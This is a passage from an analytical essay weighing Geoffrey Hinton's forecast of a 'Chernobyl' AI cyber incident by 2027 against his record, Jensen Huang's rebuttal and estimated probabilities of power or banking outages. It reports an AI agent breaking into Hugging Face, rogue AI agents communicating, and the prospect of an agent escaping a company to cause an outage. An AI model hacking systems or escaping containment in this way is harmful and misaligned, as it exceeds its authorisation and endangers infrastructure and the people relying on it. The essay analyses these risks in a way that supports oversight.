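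Forecasters have underestimated AI hacking before. In 2025 the NCSC thought an advanced attack automated from start to finish was unlikely before 2027, according to the compliance company ISMS.online. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. People may argue over whether that attack was advanced enough to count, but the agency plainly expected slower progress. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by December the agency was calling the latest test results "a significant step up in cyber capability".

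Senior security officials seem to worry about the same targets as Hinton but have been reluctant to give numbers. In February 2026, Axios asked seven former officials and other experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like, and several named electricity and water. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, feared attackers might cut the power and disable the backup systems needed to restore it. He was describing what could happen, which isn't evidence for any particular date.

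### Hinton's record, and Jensen Huang's attack on it

Hinton's best-known failed prediction is about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training them because AI would do the job better within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended in November 2026, and hospitals still employ radiologists in large numbers. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 per cent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

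That defence is partly fair, because AI did become very useful for reading scans. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to do, and take responsibility for the result. Hinton judged what a neural network could learn much better than how soon hospitals would change. His November 2026 forecast could fail in the same way. AI has become extremely good at breaking into simulated networks, and he may again be assuming that large effects in the outside world will follow quickly. In his favour, an attacker doesn't need permission, whereas a hospital that wants to replace a doctor needs approval from regulators and insurers.

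Hinton has also underestimated the pace of AI, saying in April 2025 that it had developed faster than he expected. His record gives reason to doubt the precision of his dates, but it doesn't show that he always predicts things too soon.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went much further in September 2026, telling the journalist Ezra Klein that "all of [Hinton's] predictions have been wrong" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang was objecting to Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity in the coming decades, which he called "not grounded on science".

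Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October, three weeks before the interview about Chernobyl. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. He added that people once said rogue AI agents communicating with one another were just science fiction, "and it's all happened."

Huang's claim is too sweeping. The summer's incidents confirmed at least some of Hinton's warnings about AI agents, and it is too early to call an estimate about the coming decades wrong. Nvidia earns most of its money from AI, though this doesn't make Huang mistaken. His case against the number itself is stronger, because no calculation or past record supports 10 to 20 per cent over, say, 3 per cent. Hinton's reply is still good, because the loss would be so great that either figure would justify strong precautions.

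But Hinton can't use the bus argument to defend what he said in November. A 10 per cent risk of extinction can be a sound estimate even if humanity survives, but he predicted that "we'll see Chernobyl" by the end of 2027, which will turn out to be right or wrong. If neither event has happened by then, he could not fairly say he had only been pointing to a risk.

On the day he replied to Huang, Hinton also signed an open letter with about 400 other scientists. The signatories call for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and to keep a record of failures. Such a record would help establish whether an AI agent had escaped from a company and started an outage, but it would be little help with criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

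### Putting the figures together

If the past rate rises two- to fourfold, the chance of a cyberattack causing a large enough power cut is 10 to 19 per cent. Some of those attacks would succeed without AI, especially if they were the work of a government's hackers in wartime. If AI made the difference in about two-thirds of cases, the chance of the strict version is 7 to 13 per cent. For the financial outage, doubling the 2 per cent from the longer record and applying the same two-thirds gives somewhat less than 3 per cent. The chance of at least one of these events is about 12 per cent.

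The looser versions are much more likely. With the same two- to fourfold rise, the chance of the smaller power cut is between 27 and 47 per cent, and the chance of a large bank losing most of its services for a week is at least as high. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one happening is about even and may be considerably higher. AI would probably play some part, because most capable attackers will be using it for something by 2027, though investigators might not be able to prove it. Someone who wanted Hinton to be right could cite such an event, though ordinary storms in many countries cut power to 100,000 people for two hours, and few world leaders would compare that with Chernobyl.
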